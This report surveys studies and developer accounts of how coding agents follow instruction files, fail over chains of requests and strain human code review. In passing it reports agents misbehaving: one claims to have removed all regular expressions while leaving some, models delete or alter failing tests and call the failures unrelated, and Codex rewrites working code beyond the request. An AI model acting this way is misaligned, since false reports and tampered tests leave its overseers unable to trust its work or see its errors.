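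In *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?* (2026), Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues tested a similar rule on newer models in November. They added it, in four wordings, to the real instruction files of ten projects. A session counted as compliant only if every function had the comment.

| Wording | Claude Opus 5 (%) | Claude Sonnet 5 (%) | gpt-oss-120b (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the comment to every function you add or modify | 78.0 | 71.6 | 6.7 |
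| The same, with a reason | 77.2 | 49.4 | 20.4 |
| Never add or modify a function without the comment | 70.7 | 17.3 | 0.4 |
| If you add or modify a function, add the comment | 64.2 | 35.6 | 0.8 |

A fourth model, Qwen3-Coder-Next, stayed below 1.5% with every wording. The two open-weight models ran in a different agent, qwen-code, which may partly explain their low scores. The researchers also tried only one sentence per style, so some of the gaps could come from the particular sentences. Still, in more than a fifth of its sessions, the best model failed to follow a rule that a beginner could follow, and Sonnet 5's rate ranged from 17% to 72% depending on the wording.

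The "if" wording did worse than the direct wording with all three models in the table. Much of Chang's file uses this "if" form, as in "If uncertain, ask rather than guess" and "If 200 lines could be 50, rewrite it." Chang's conditions are also much harder to recognise. An agent can easily tell that it is modifying a function, but to follow Chang's rules it has to notice that it is guessing or that a shorter design exists. Karpathy's complaint was that agents don't notice these things. In MenuGen, a rule to ask when uncertain would have helped only if Claude had been uncertain about matching payments by email address.

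In real projects, compliance looks similar on average but much more variable from one instruction to another. Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, collected instruction files and 6,541 commits by agents from 268 repositories, and had a language model write scripts to check individual instructions. Agents followed the average instruction 59.8% of the time. They followed 54.4% of the instructions in every relevant commit, 37.3% in none, and the remaining 8.3% in some but not all.

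That split is probably exaggerated, because half of the instructions had three or fewer relevant commits and about a quarter had only one, which allows a score of only 0% or 100%. The scripts were also unreliable, and a manual check found that only 71% of them measured what they were supposed to. Some instructions probably scored 100% because the agent would have done the same thing without being told, a problem that McMillan's odd comment avoids.

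Voria and colleagues could check only instructions that leave evidence in the files when followed. They could not check even a clear instruction such as "run the linter", because the finished code doesn't show whether the agent ran it. "State your assumptions" would be harder still to check, so a team that adds Chang's first rule to its project has no easy way to find out whether agents are following it.

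### One sentence that worked

Agents can also follow written instructions too closely. October's *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* tested Claude Code, running Sonnet 5.5, and Codex, running GPT-6 Sol, on 40 small Python projects whose instruction files were deliberately out of date. For example, a file might specify `print` for reporting messages, while all the existing code used `logging`. Each agent had to add a feature.

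The agents followed the outdated file in 90.1% of their choices. Claude Code mentioned the conflict in 79 of its 80 runs but usually followed the file anyway, while Codex mentioned it in two runs. In 20 runs, Codex rewrote working code to match the file, removing a median of 198 lines. The project's original tests then failed in 17 of those runs.

Agents obey an outdated rule 90% of the time but often forget `@tracked`. This is probably because an agent reporting a message has to choose between `print` and `logging` anyway, and can simply follow the file, while the `@tracked` comment is an extra task that the code doesn't need. If so, many of Karpathy's complaints are more like the forgotten comment, since an agent can finish a feature without listing its assumptions or looking for a simpler design.

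The researchers then added one sentence to the user's personal instruction file, telling the agent to follow the existing code whenever the documentation disagreed with it and to report each inconsistency. The share of choices that followed the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%, and the test pass rate rose from 89.4% to 100%. Codex stopped rewriting existing code, and both agents reported the conflicts in every run.

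This is good evidence that a written instruction can work. That instruction did far better than the twelve general rules that Do and colleagues tried, which hardly changed the average rate of violations. It also did better than a plain request to preserve the original code, which reduced Claude Opus 4.7's unnecessary editing by only about a fifth in tests by Zhu and colleagues.

The sentence is conditional, like the wording that did worst with Opus 5, but the agent can recognise this condition by reading two files, and the sentence specifies exactly what to do next. "Simplicity First" has neither advantage. A programmer can write a precise instruction about choosing between `print` and `logging` because they already know the alternatives, but they can't write one against an assumption they haven't thought of.

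The sentence could also backfire. Suppose a team decides to move from `print` to `logging` and updates CLAUDE.md before changing the code. An agent given this sentence would keep using `print`, so the team would need the opposite instruction. The study covers only projects in which the file was out of date.

### Adding a rule after each mistake

One way to get precise rules is to write them after mistakes happen. Boris Cherny's team at Anthropic shares a single CLAUDE.md and adds a note whenever Claude does something wrong, according to goelh in *The Man Who Stopped Writing Code (And Started Running a Fleet)*. The team keeps the file to about 100 lines and deletes anything that hasn't been relevant in the past two weeks. Claude formats its code correctly about 90% of the time, and the team fixes the rest with a hook instead of relying on the file.

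Anthropic's *Give Claude context* similarly recommends adding one line when Claude gets something wrong twice. Unlike Claude's apology to Karpathy over MenuGen, such a line would carry the lesson beyond the conversation. A line such as "match payments to users by user ID" would probably prevent the same error next time. It wouldn't prevent a different wrong assumption, such as one about refunds or time zones, so each kind of mistake has to happen at least once.

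Few teams seem to be as strict about deleting rules as Cherny's. *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?* (Chakrabarti, 2026) tracked 247,694 instructions in 1,867 repositories. The number of instructions in a file more than tripled over its recorded life, with a median of 39 at the end. About two-thirds of the deleted instructions disappeared when someone removed at least three quarters of a file at once. Files grew faster after such a purge than before it.

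Chakrabarti's explanation is that people forget why they added an instruction. Adding one is easy, but to delete it safely, they need to know that the mistake it was meant to prevent won't return. Testing instructions one at a time isn't enough, because two may prevent the same mistake, which would then return only if both were removed. A thorough test would have to try every combination, which for 39 instructions means 2³⁹, or about 550 billion. The data fit this explanation, since people were less likely to delete an instruction the longer it had been in a file. Only 0.9% of the instructions had a recorded reason.

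Chakrabarti then simulated the process with writing tasks. One model maintained a list of instructions for another, using only feedback about which hidden requirements the second model had failed to meet. After 51 rounds, the list had 211% more instructions than it needed. When the first model could attach a comment explaining each instruction, the excess was 1.4%. Both lists satisfied 44% of the requirements. In a small test on real repositories, however, pruning with the help of comments improved instruction-following by 17.7%.

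Claude Code already supports comments of this kind. It removes HTML comments from CLAUDE.md before the model receives the file, so a team can explain a rule to its future maintainers without giving the agent more to read:

```html
<!-- Added after a customer paid from a second email
     address and never received the credits. -->
Match payments to users by user ID, never by email address.
```

Hiding the reason from the agent may even help, since Sonnet 5 followed the `@tracked` rule less often when the rule came with one.

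McMillan's results suggest that a file's length alone does little harm. The greater danger is that old rules become false and agents keep following them. Anthropic's help page calls outdated instructions "worse than none". Claude Code now has a command, `/doctor prompt-audit`, that looks for outdated or contradictory instructions (*Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, 2026).

### Rules the agents already had

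The rules a programmer writes in CLAUDE.md add to Anthropic's system prompt, which already had some rules about unrequested work. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) quotes from the old prompt, which told Claude to write no comments by default and to create no planning or analysis documents "unless the user asks for them".

Such rules evidently did not fully remove the faults. Claude Code was presumably still using the old prompt with Opus 4.7, the model in Zhenylenko's test, yet it wrote fewer unrequested documents once the four rules repeated the instruction. Zhenylenko suspects that Claude Code's quality fell because the new rules added restrictions to an already restrictive system prompt.

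Rules from different places can also conflict. Anthropic found single requests in its own staff's sessions that contained both "leave documentation as appropriate" and "DO NOT add comments". Claude usually worked out what the user wanted, but resolving the contradiction took effort. In July 2026, Anthropic announced that it had removed more than 80% of the system prompt for models such as Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. It replaced the ban on comments with an instruction to match the comments, naming and style of the surrounding code.

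Anthropic believes the newer models have better judgement and need fewer rules. That may be true, but an evaluation that checks only whether code works wouldn't detect a deleted comment or a needless abstraction. Anthropic doesn't report separate results for such faults. It now advises developers to describe the project briefly in CLAUDE.md and spend most of the file on the traps in its code, because a model can't easily work those out for itself.

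Other companies are also relying less on prompts to control their agents. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol et al., 2026) compared the source code of eight coding agents in April and July 2026 and found that rules about behaviour were moving from prompts into configuration settings. The software can enforce some of those settings itself, as it does hooks, but they are no better than hooks at detecting a wrong assumption.

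## The supervision Karpathy said agents need

Karpathy's other remedy was to watch the agents, at least on code that matters, because a person can sometimes spot a wrong assumption that no hook or setting would catch.

According to the description of his setup in the thread that bigwheels started, Karpathy kept "a small few" Claude Code sessions in terminal windows on the left of his screen and an IDE on the right "for viewing the code + manual edits". The agents wrote most of the code, while he read their changes and fixed small things himself.

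This explains why he thought it was too early to drop the IDE. If an agent removes the comment about the bank from the shop's `retry_payment` because the comment looks unimportant, its summary at the end of the task probably won't mention the change, but a programmer with the file open can see that the line has gone.

He was also sceptical of agent swarms, in which many agents work in parallel, often with some handing out work to others. He didn't argue the point in detail, but it follows from the rest of his advice. One person can watch three sessions, but with thirty they would have to rely on summaries or let other agents do the reading. He called the hype too much "for right now", so he was judging the models of that winter.

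Karpathy wrote that plan mode made things better, but he didn't say which faults it reduced. It probably helps most with wrong assumptions and overcomplicated designs, because both can show up in a plan. A plan for MenuGen might have contained the line "match each payment to the account with the same email address", which is much easier to object to than the same decision in several hundred lines of code. A plan is less likely to reveal that the agent will delete a comment, since the agent tends to do that while carrying out the plan.

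Plan mode makes the programmer wait for the plan, read it and approve it, even for a change that takes a minute. Karpathy wanted a "lightweight inline plan mode" but didn't describe it further. Presumably the agent would mention a doubtful choice in a line or two while it worked, and he could object. This may be harder to build than it sounds, because in the SWE-CLAR experiments two of the weaker models did much worse when they could keep questioning the client while they coded.

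### Giving the agent success criteria

Karpathy also described a way to do less watching. *LLM Coding Notes* quotes the advice: "Don't tell it what to do, give it success criteria and watch it go." Success criteria are conditions that the agent can check for itself, such as tests that must pass. *LLM Coding Notes* lists three versions of the method:

- Have the agent write the tests first, then work on the code until they pass.
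- Connect the agent to a web browser, so that it can open the page it has built, see what is wrong and try again.
- Have it write a simple version that is obviously correct, then ask for a faster version that gives the same results.

In each case the agent gets feedback without waiting for a person, so it can use the persistence Karpathy admired. In April he added that models are strongest at tasks a program can check, because of how AI companies train them.

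The owner of the imaginary shop wants to flag accidental duplicate orders, where the same customer orders the same items twice within ten minutes.

1. The agent writes a simple function that compares every order with every other order. It is easy to read but slow, since 20,000 orders make about 200 million pairs.
2. The programmer asks for a faster version and sets a criterion: on 1,000 random lists containing plenty of near-duplicates, the two versions must flag exactly the same orders.
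3. The agent sorts the orders into ten-minute blocks, such as 12:00 to 12:10 and 12:10 to 12:20, and compares only orders in the same block. This is much faster, but it misses an order placed at 12:09 and repeated at 12:11.
4. The comparison fails and shows the agent which orders it missed. The agent changes the function to check the neighbouring block too, and the results match.

Nobody had to think of the 12:09 case in advance. But the comparison can miss an error that both versions share. Suppose a customer orders a lamp, cancels it, and orders it again five minutes later with a different delivery address. Both versions ignore the cancellation and flag the second order as a duplicate, so the comparison passes. The agent assumed that cancelled orders count, and the criterion contains the same assumption. A programmer who reads the simple version might notice this, which is a good reason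 to keep it short.

The comparison also doesn't show whether the fast version is 20 lines long or 300, or whether the agent deleted a comment in another function along the way. And the simple version becomes dead code unless somebody moves it into the tests. Success criteria therefore help mainly with mistakes in carrying out the task. They catch a wrong assumption only if the person or agent who wrote the criteria didn't share it.

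### Twenty requests with nobody watching

A programmer who trusts these checks might give an agent one request after another and never look at the code. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, published in November, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) tested how well this works.

They built 280 chains of 20 consecutive requests from the histories of 140 open-source Python projects. Each request came from a real change by the project's developers and the tests for that change. A language model turned the tests into a written specification, which the agent had to implement without seeing the tests. The agent handled each request in a fresh conversation, starting from the code it had left after the previous request. The researchers ran the hidden tests after each request but never told the agent the result.

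A chain counted as completed if the final code passed all of its tests. The stricter score also required the agent to get each request right when it was made and never cause a previously passing test to fail.

| Model | Chains completed (%) | Completed with no miss or broken test (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 66.7 | 55.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61.6 | 50.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.2 | 38.7 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 51.5 | 38.2 |
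| GLM-5.3 | 51.2 | 39.8 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 51.1 | 40.9 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 50.3 | 37.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.2 | 33.3 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2 | 33.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.2 | 27.5 |

On average, the agents completed 51% of the chains, and completed fewer than two in five without a miss or a broken test. But progress has been fast. The share of completed chains rose from 39% with Opus 4.8, which Anthropic released in May 2026, to 67% with Opus 5.5, released in September.

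These scores look poor next to the agents' success rate on single requests, which averaged about 95% when they started from the developers' own code. But a small error rate adds up quickly. If every request had an independent 95% chance of success, the chance of getting 20 right in a row would be

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

or 36%, which is close to the strict average in the table. Halving the error rate to 2.5% would raise it to 60%.

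The calculation is only an approximation, because the requests are not independent. Some chains are much harder than others. On the first attempt, all ten models failed on 16% of the chains and all ten succeeded on another 16%. If the models' failures had been unrelated, each group would have had an expected size of less than one of the 280 chains. Repeated attempts by the same model were not independent either. With a 50% chance each time, eight independent attempts would include at least one success 99.6% of the time, but the average in the experiment was 71%.

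When failures cluster like this, agents complete more chains than the simple multiplication predicts. Suppose an agent succeeds at 99% of the requests in half of the chains and 91% in the other half. Its average is still 95%, but it would complete 82% of the easier chains and 15% of the harder ones without a mistake, or about 48% overall.

One mistake also makes the next more likely. A request that starts from broken code fails about twice as often as one that starts from clean code. These later failures can't affect the strict score, because the first mistake already fails the chain, but they leave more to repair by the end. Agents sometimes repair an old mistake while working on something else, so more chains end up complete than finish without a mistake.

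The 95% figure may also be a little high. While preparing the benchmark, Cuadron and Gupta had two models attempt each specification from the developers' code, and the models together solved only 78%. They then rewrote some of the unsolved specifications because these left out behaviour the tests required.

### Who can catch the mistakes

The agents had trouble because they were building on mistakes that nobody had caught. When all the earlier requests had passed their tests, agents did about as well with their own code as with the developers', with an average difference of one percentage point. Pan and colleagues had found much the same over sequences of three changes.

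Agents usually tested their work before submitting it, but their own tests barely lowered the chance of such mistakes. This is a reason for caution about Karpathy's tests-first method, at least when the agent writes the tests.

To test whether a second agent would notice what the first one missed, the researchers had each model judge 2,180 finished implementations, half of them wrong, without telling it who had written them. The models were right 53% of the time, barely better than chance. The Claude, GLM and Kimi models accepted 77–95% of the wrong implementations, while the GPT models rejected 41–58% of the correct ones. These results count against swarms in which agents approve one another's work, and against relying on fresh-context review alone, though a reviewer with more information might do better.

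A very small amount of outside help raised the average share of completed chains from 51% to 59%. After each failed request, the researchers told the agent only that verification had failed and gave it one chance to repair the code. The gain for individual models ranged from 1 to 22 percentage points, and for three of the ten it was too small to rule out chance. The blind repairs also broke working tests, increasing the share of chains where this happened by 3 to 9 points.

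More specific feedback worked better. When the researchers told GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 only that something was wrong, and repeated this after each failed repair, the models fixed a little over half of their misses in up to eight rounds. Naming the failing tests once helped about as much as three rounds of that feedback. Karpathy's "couldn't you just do this instead?" is even more specific, because it tells the agent what to write.

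In this experiment, the message came from hidden tests that caught every failure they covered, whereas a person trying out a feature will miss some. Occasional false alarms did little harm, since completion fell by at most two points when the researchers rejected one correct submission in ten. A programmer who suspects a problem is therefore probably right to say so. Cuadron and Gupta also advise trying each feature before asking for the next one, because a mistake did no further harm once it was repaired.

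BOBA probably understates how much supervision everyday work needs. Its specifications averaged about 600 words per request, far more than most people type, which left less room for wrong assumptions about what the user wants. The tests also did not check for needless abstractions or deleted comments. However, the agents could not ask questions or remember earlier requests, and a Claude Code user can let them do both.

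### Whether people can keep watching

Close supervision depends on people who can read the code and have time to do it. Karpathy wrote that he was "slowly starting to atrophy" his ability to write code by hand. But The Decoder reported that he considers writing code and judging it to be separate abilities, so a programmer who has lost some of the ability to write code can still review it well.

That is plausible for details. By April, Karpathy had forgotten whether certain array functions call an option `keepdims` or `keep_dim`, and he didn't mind because agents can supply the name. He thought he still needed to know whether an operation copies data or gives another view of it, since otherwise he couldn't tell that an agent was wasting memory. But good reviewing sometimes requires coming up with an alternative, as he did with the 1,000-line program. That is closer to writing than to judging,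 and nobody knows yet whether this ability fades too.

Finding time to review is the more immediate problem. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company in July and August. Of those who could compare with the time before AI-written code, 56% said keeping up with reviews had become harder and 22% said easier. Asked how often their reviews were less thorough than they wanted, 47% said more often than before and 19% said less often.

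Developers often can't help reviewers understand the code they submit. Reviewers were more likely to say that developers had become less able to explain their changes (49%) than more able (26%), presumably because an agent had written them. One developer told the researchers, "I no longer had patience to sit and read line by line." That developer's job was to watch the code closely, and Karpathy's advice relies on people being able to keep doing so for months.

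Developers who used AI for reviewing reported slightly more difficulty keeping up than those who didn't, although most thought it made their reviews better and faster. Newman and colleagues suspect this is because overloaded reviewers are more likely to turn to AI. Only 9% of the invited developers responded, and those who were struggling may have been more willing to respond.

Code review records also suggest that people check AI-assisted changes less. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers pull requests from 224 organisations that develop AI. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests with no detectable AI use, but the share was typically about eight percentage points lower for those with detectable use. By June 2026, the number of human comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of its early 2024 level for AI-assisted changes and to 46%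 for other changes. Undetected AI use may explain part of the drop for other changes.

Faros AI's *The Acceleration Whiplash* (2026), which covers 22,000 developers, compares each team's two quarters of lowest AI use with its two quarters of highest use. In the high-use quarters, the median time in review was 441.5% higher, and the average was roughly three times as high. Teams also merged 31.3% more pull requests without any review.

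The review times come from systems that track a task's status, so a change that sits untouched over a weekend can add two days. Reviewers didn't necessarily spend five times as long reading. Teams' use of AI also grew over the period, so the comparison is partly between earlier and later quarters, and other things may have changed in between. Faros AI doesn't give the original share of unreviewed changes. It also sells software for monitoring engineering teams, so it has an interest in finding problems.

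The figures also don't establish a trend from year to year. Faros AI's 2025 report, which *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) quotes, put the increase in review time at 91%, but the company warns that its two reports cover different samples.

### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is a closer study of one company, whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

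The company reached its goal in the tenth month. Active developers opened an average of 44.3 pull requests each in April 2026, up from 21.2 in early 2025. The changes also became larger, so developers hadn't simply split the same work into smaller pieces. After allowing for other changes at the company, He and colleagues estimate that AI raised output per developer by about 46%.

The total number of pull requests roughly tripled, while the number of people reviewing them grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to deal with. The company responded mainly by automating reviews:

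- The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%.
- The share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%.
- The share with an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%.

The typical reviewer still wrote comments on about three pull requests a month but approved twice as many without comment. This is nearly the opposite of watching agents like a hawk, yet the share of changes that undid earlier ones did not rise. If reviewers were letting through many serious mistakes by agents, reversals would probably have jumped. Perhaps much of the lost human review had not been catching many serious mistakes.

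However, somebody has to notice a mistake before they can undo it, and undoing the whole change is often the wrong remedy. If customers complained about missing MenuGen credits, a developer would fix the matching rather than remove payments from the app. At this company, bug fixes per developer grew 2.6-fold by the researchers' estimate, while pull requests overall grew 1.8-fold. The researchers can't tell whether developers were fixing old bugs or new ones. They did not find an unusual number of fixes soon after AI-written changes, but they could only roughly match fixes to changes.

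The study is therefore good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. It is much weaker evidence about bloated code, because nobody reverts code just for being too long.

### How Karpathy's own supervision loosened

Karpathy had also begun to supervise agents less closely. In *From Vibe Coding to Agentic Engineering*, the transcript of the April talk, he says the code from the newest models "just came out fine". He kept asking for more, couldn't remember when he had last corrected an agent, and trusted the system more and more until he was vibe coding.

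He was describing December, before he wrote the January notes, though people often take this as a change since then. In January, edits and touch-ups were still 20% of his coding, which is hard to reconcile with not remembering a correction. The type of work may explain some of the discrepancy. In the talk, he said his new trust had led to an endless series of side projects, whereas his January warning concerned code that people "actually care about". He may also have remembered December as smoother than it was.

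Karpathy had become more interested in how much he could delegate. In March, Fortune (2026) quoted him as being in a "state of psychosis" over what was possible with agents, "trying to push it to the limit". Autoresearch, his project from that month, relies on the success-criteria method, because the agent can measure for itself which experiments work.

Even so, he told his audience in April that people remained in charge of the taste, the judgement and "a little bit of oversight", and he compared agents to interns. He distinguished vibe coding from "agentic engineering", his term for professional work with agents, in which "You're still responsible for your software, just as before". One reason was that the models' abilities were uneven. He said Claude Opus 4.7 could restructure a program of 100,000 lines, but it told him to walk when he asked whether to drive or walk to a car wash 50 metres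 away.

Karpathy also changed his mind about planning. In January, he wanted a lighter plan mode, but in April he said he didn't even like plan mode, although it was "obviously" useful, and preferred to work out a very detailed specification with the agent. This moves much of the supervision to before the agent starts coding, but engineers still have to check the code afterward. Karpathy's published summary of the talk lists reading diffs and writing tests among their duties, and the BOBA agents needed those checks even with detailed specifications.

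## Other developers who reported the same faults

Karpathy's list comes from one person working mostly on his own projects, so it would be more convincing if other programmers had run into the same faults that winter. Several wrote about their experience between January and March 2026, but some were responding to Karpathy, and repeating his list doesn't independently confirm it.

### What Osmani repeated and what he saw

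Software engineer Addy Osmani, writing as addyo, published an essay on the "80% problem" on 28 January, two days after Karpathy's post. Its section on what agents get wrong mostly restates the post, including Karpathy's examples of the 1,000 lines of code that should have been 100 and the agent's cheerful "Of course!". Osmani gives the faults names, such as "assumption propagation" and "abstraction bloat", and adds that a developer might notice a wrong assumption only five pull requests later.

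Osmani also leaves out Karpathy's remark that things got better in plan mode. Osmani writes only that the faults persist "despite plan mode", which can be true even if plan mode helped.

On his own teams, addyo had seen code that looked right in review but broke three commits later, when somebody changed a neighbouring system. That sounds like the result of a wrong assumption, although he gives no details. He had also let Claude write a feature he had been putting off for days. The tests passed, and he skimmed the code and merged it, but three days later he couldn't explain how it worked.

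The second story isn't evidence for Karpathy's list. As far as we know, the feature was correct, compact and exactly what Osmani had asked for. His problem was that he didn't understand it, which could happen even with an agent that never made a mistake.

### Comprehension debt

Osmani calls this problem "comprehension debt". He credits the term to Jeremy Twei, while Note's *Comprehension debt* credits Jason Gorman, who supposedly coined it in 2025. Osmani's *Comprehension Debt* (March 2026) defines it as the growing gap between how much code a system contains and how much of it any person understands. Storey (2026) discusses nearly the same idea under the name "cognitive debt", which builds up in developers' heads even when the code is easy to read.

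Suppose two programmers wrote the imaginary shop's first 10,000 lines and know them well. Over six months, agents add 20,000 lines, and the programmers read a quarter of these properly. They now understand at most 15,000 of the 30,000 lines. The shop works and the tests pass, so they see no sign of a problem. Then the bank changes its rules on repeat charges, and neither programmer knows which parts of the program charge cards.

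Technical debt, meaning shortcuts that make code harder to change later, is easier to notice. A developer often takes the shortcut on purpose, knows roughly where it is, and can set aside a week to fix it.

The best evidence Osmani cites is a randomised trial by Anthropic in which 52 engineers had to learn a new library. Those with AI assistance took about as long as those without it, but scored 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67%. Osmani calls this "17% lower", but the difference is 17 percentage points, which makes the score about a quarter lower. The largest gap was in debugging. Anthropic sells coding agents and had no commercial reason to want this result. However, the trial measured how well individuals learned a library and did not test whether a team understands a program it has maintained for years.

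More careful reading may not prevent the problem. In *On AI Coding and Its Discontents*, Newport describes a senior engineer who told him in January that Claude Code had changed his job "overnight". Months later, the engineer wrote that features he had generated with it had crashed his company's product twice, which he blamed on hard-to-spot bugs and a temptation to skip the review. One of Newport's readers fixed a bug with the newer Claude Fable, spent several days going over the code, and got it through a strict review by colleagues, but a week later could "barely explain it" to a manager.

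### Steering the agent instead of reading its code

Another response is to reduce the amount of unfamiliar code developers have to read. In *Read Less, Steer More*, the programmer Edward Yang, who blogs as ezyang, describes coaching junior developers who found that agents made them read far more code than before and asked how to get better at reading it. He told them instead to treat the agent as "a really fast typist", to demand a justification for anything that didn't make sense, and to insist on the design they wanted.

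The request to add an order number to the shop's payments shows why this could help. If the programmer writes "Add the order number to each payment", the agent has to decide which lines to change. If the programmer writes "Pass `order.number` to `bank.charge` as `reference` and change nothing else", almost nothing is left to decide. The programmer then knows what the diff should look like before opening it, and would immediately notice a missing three-second pause.

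This is nearly the opposite of Karpathy's advice to give an agent success criteria rather than instructions. But Yang is writing for people who want to understand the code line by line, which few people need to do for a weekend dashboard. His method also gives up some of the speed and requires a programmer who already has a design in mind. He recommends that programmers who work out a design by typing write the code themselves, at least at first.

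He suggests that beginners spend some time with automatic acceptance of edits turned off, so that they have to read each change as it arrives. He thinks experienced users are better off with it on.

Steering, like a written rule, can't prevent a mistake the programmer hasn't thought of. Yang doesn't list agents' faults, and mentions Karpathy only in connection with vibe coding.

### Two weeks at New York University

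The most useful report for checking Karpathy's list is *Two Weeks of Working With Coding Agents on One Project*, which appeared on New York University's computer science site. Its author worked at least 15 hours a day on a Python program that reads code in a specialised language and analyses it without running it. The author mainly used Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.5, and occasionally Codex, and doesn't mention Karpathy.

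Some of the complaints match Karpathy's. The agents duplicated so much that a developer could "easily get" 2,000 lines of Python before realising that most of them repeated existing code. They also tended to forget CLAUDE.md, even though the author wrote one for each module and listed things to avoid. This may be partly because the modules' files were in subfolders, which Claude Code doesn't check at the start of a session.

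The author found another habit the "most annoying". The program had to decide whether a word was a variable, a theorem or a definition, and the agent tried to do this with regular expressions (patterns for matching text). It recognised that they weren't sufficient and added rules of thumb, such as treating any word of fewer than three characters as a variable. When the author told it to remove all the regular expressions, it left some in and reported that it had removed them all.

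The agent also tended to write code that fitted only the example it was given. Sometimes it identified the root cause of a bug, said fixing it would be a lot of work, and patched the symptom instead. One of Newport's readers saw something similar in complex reinsurance software, where the changes for one large ticket worked for the case at hand but broke all the others.

This is consistent with Karpathy's complaint about 1,000-line constructions, even though the agent here did too little. Small patches can also bloat a program, as they did to the `forge` program in SlopCodeBench. The remedy was the same as Karpathy's. The author supplied a high-level idea for a better design, and the agent implemented it efficiently.

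Karpathy's list does not cover what the agents did with their tests. When the author showed an agent an input that the program handled wrongly, it would fix the code, check the result with a one-off command, and move on without saving the check. A saved check, known as a regression test, can be rerun to catch a later change that breaks the same input again. But the agents often forgot to rerun even their old test cases after a change.

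The agents treated data analysis the same way. Towards the end of the project, the author needed tables of results, and the agents produced them but almost never kept the code unless asked. This is arguably worse than not saving a test, because without the code an author can't tell whether a surprising number in a table is real or the result of a script that dropped half the rows.

The agents were very good at comparing long inputs and outputs, often making around 100 tool calls for a single comparison. But after one or two careful comparisons, Claude Code would switch to a quick script and stop inspecting the rest, so the author started giving it about five pairs at a time. The author estimated that the coding would have taken about a month without agents and possibly produced more bugs, but expected better code from their graduate students than from the agents.

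### New projects, old projects and tests

Osmani thinks agents do best on new projects with small teams. A mature program depends on unwritten rules, which an agent can't follow because it has no way to discover them. The shop's three-second pause would be such a rule if no comment in the code explained it.

Commenters in the thread that bigwheels started disagreed about using agents on existing code. keerthiko assumed that notes like Karpathy's are almost always about new projects, and called it "folly" to use agents on existing code without close review, except for changes that don't touch the business logic. reubenmorais reported getting the value Karpathy described when using agents on "extremely ugly legacy code".

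A comment by fy20 may explain some of the disagreement. It compares the existing frontend and backend code of one company's product, where the same team now uses the same tools (mostly Opus 4.5 in the editor Cursor). The frontend had three or four competing ways of managing state and few tests. The agent struggled there and sometimes broke state that it "didnt realise was used elsewhere", though fy20 had seen people make the same mistake. The backend had good tests, and the agent could build almost any feature there in one attempt from a plan. Good tests and a consistent structure may therefore matter more than a project's age, and new projects may have an advantage mainly because their code has not yet become messy.

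Commenters also disagreed about quality. shawabawa3, who barely wrote code by hand any more, thought the code was better than before because agents made improvements that shawabawa3 hadn't thought of or couldn't be bothered with. mh2266 was getting "a huge amount of value" from agents on a large old codebase, but complained that Claude spread a one-line condition over many lines and added a needless comment explaining each step. mh2266 had also seen models delete failing tests, or change them until they passed and describe the failures as unrelated to their work. Deleting tests is a more serious version of Karpathy's fourth fault because it also removes the evidence that something is wrong.

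By March, people were also describing the effects on their colleagues. In an *Ask HN* thread on professional experience started by svara (2026), a developer described having to merge an AI-coded feature from another team. It ignored the main project's API design and included "a ton of error checking" and hand-written parsing that nobody needed yet. Trimming and redesigning it took over a week, which made the developer look slow next to the team that had generated it almost instantly.

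Zechner (2026), in *Thoughts on slowing the fuck down*, complained of duplicated code and "abstractions for abstractions' sake". He blamed the agents' narrow view of a project. An agent has to search for the relevant code before changing anything, and he argued that it misses more of this code in larger codebases, then duplicates what it failed to find. This explanation is plausible for very large programs, but it doesn't fit the study of code reuse described earlier, in which finding the code was rarely the problem.

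Zechner is also concerned about how quickly agents add flaws. People introduce small flaws too, but a person can write only so much code in a day and usually cleans up when the mess becomes painful. An agent keeps making the same mistake until somebody notices it and writes a rule against it, and can produce 20,000 lines in the meantime. He recommends limiting each day's generated code to what the team can review, and writing the architecture by hand.

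### How many developers worked like Karpathy

Developers who delegate little to coding agents will meet fewer of these faults, so it would help to know how many delegated as much as Karpathy. Osmani cites a poll of 5,000 developers by the programmer Armin Ronacher, but reports its results inconsistently. He first writes that 44% now write less than 10% of their code by hand and another 26% write between 10% and 50%, which leaves only 30% who could write more than half by hand. Later, he writes that 44% still write more than 90% by hand. Neither 44% figure is reliable without checking the original poll.

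A survey of more than 15,000 developers by JetBrains (2026), which sells IDEs, is more useful, although it ran from May to July. On average, developers estimated that agents wrote about 47% of their code in full, and that they wrote about 38% with some AI help and 27% entirely by hand. These shares are rough, since they add up to 112%. If 44% of developers had still been writing over 90% of their code by hand, the average handwritten share would have been at least 40%. Osmani's second version was therefore probably wrong by the summer, but the survey doesn't show whether it was true in January.

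About 22% of the developers in the survey had agents write more than 80% of their code. Karpathy's 80% describes how he works rather than lines of code, so the comparison is loose, but he was probably still in a minority half a year after his switch.

### Which faults the reports support

The table leaves out whatever Osmani repeats from Karpathy.

| Fault | On Karpathy's January list? | Who reported it |
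|---|---|---|
| Overcomplicated or verbose code | Yes | Commenters in the threads by bigwheels and svara; Zechner |
| Wrong assumptions about the code or task | Yes | *Two Weeks of Working With Coding Agents on One Project*; a commenter in the thread by bigwheels |
| Changes outside the task | Yes | A commenter in the thread by bigwheels (deleted tests) |
| Neglected instruction files | Yes | *Two Weeks of Working With Coding Agents on One Project* |
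| No questions or objections | Yes | – |
| Dead code | Yes | – |
| Duplicated code | Not by name | *Two Weeks of Working With Coding Agents on One Project*; Zechner |
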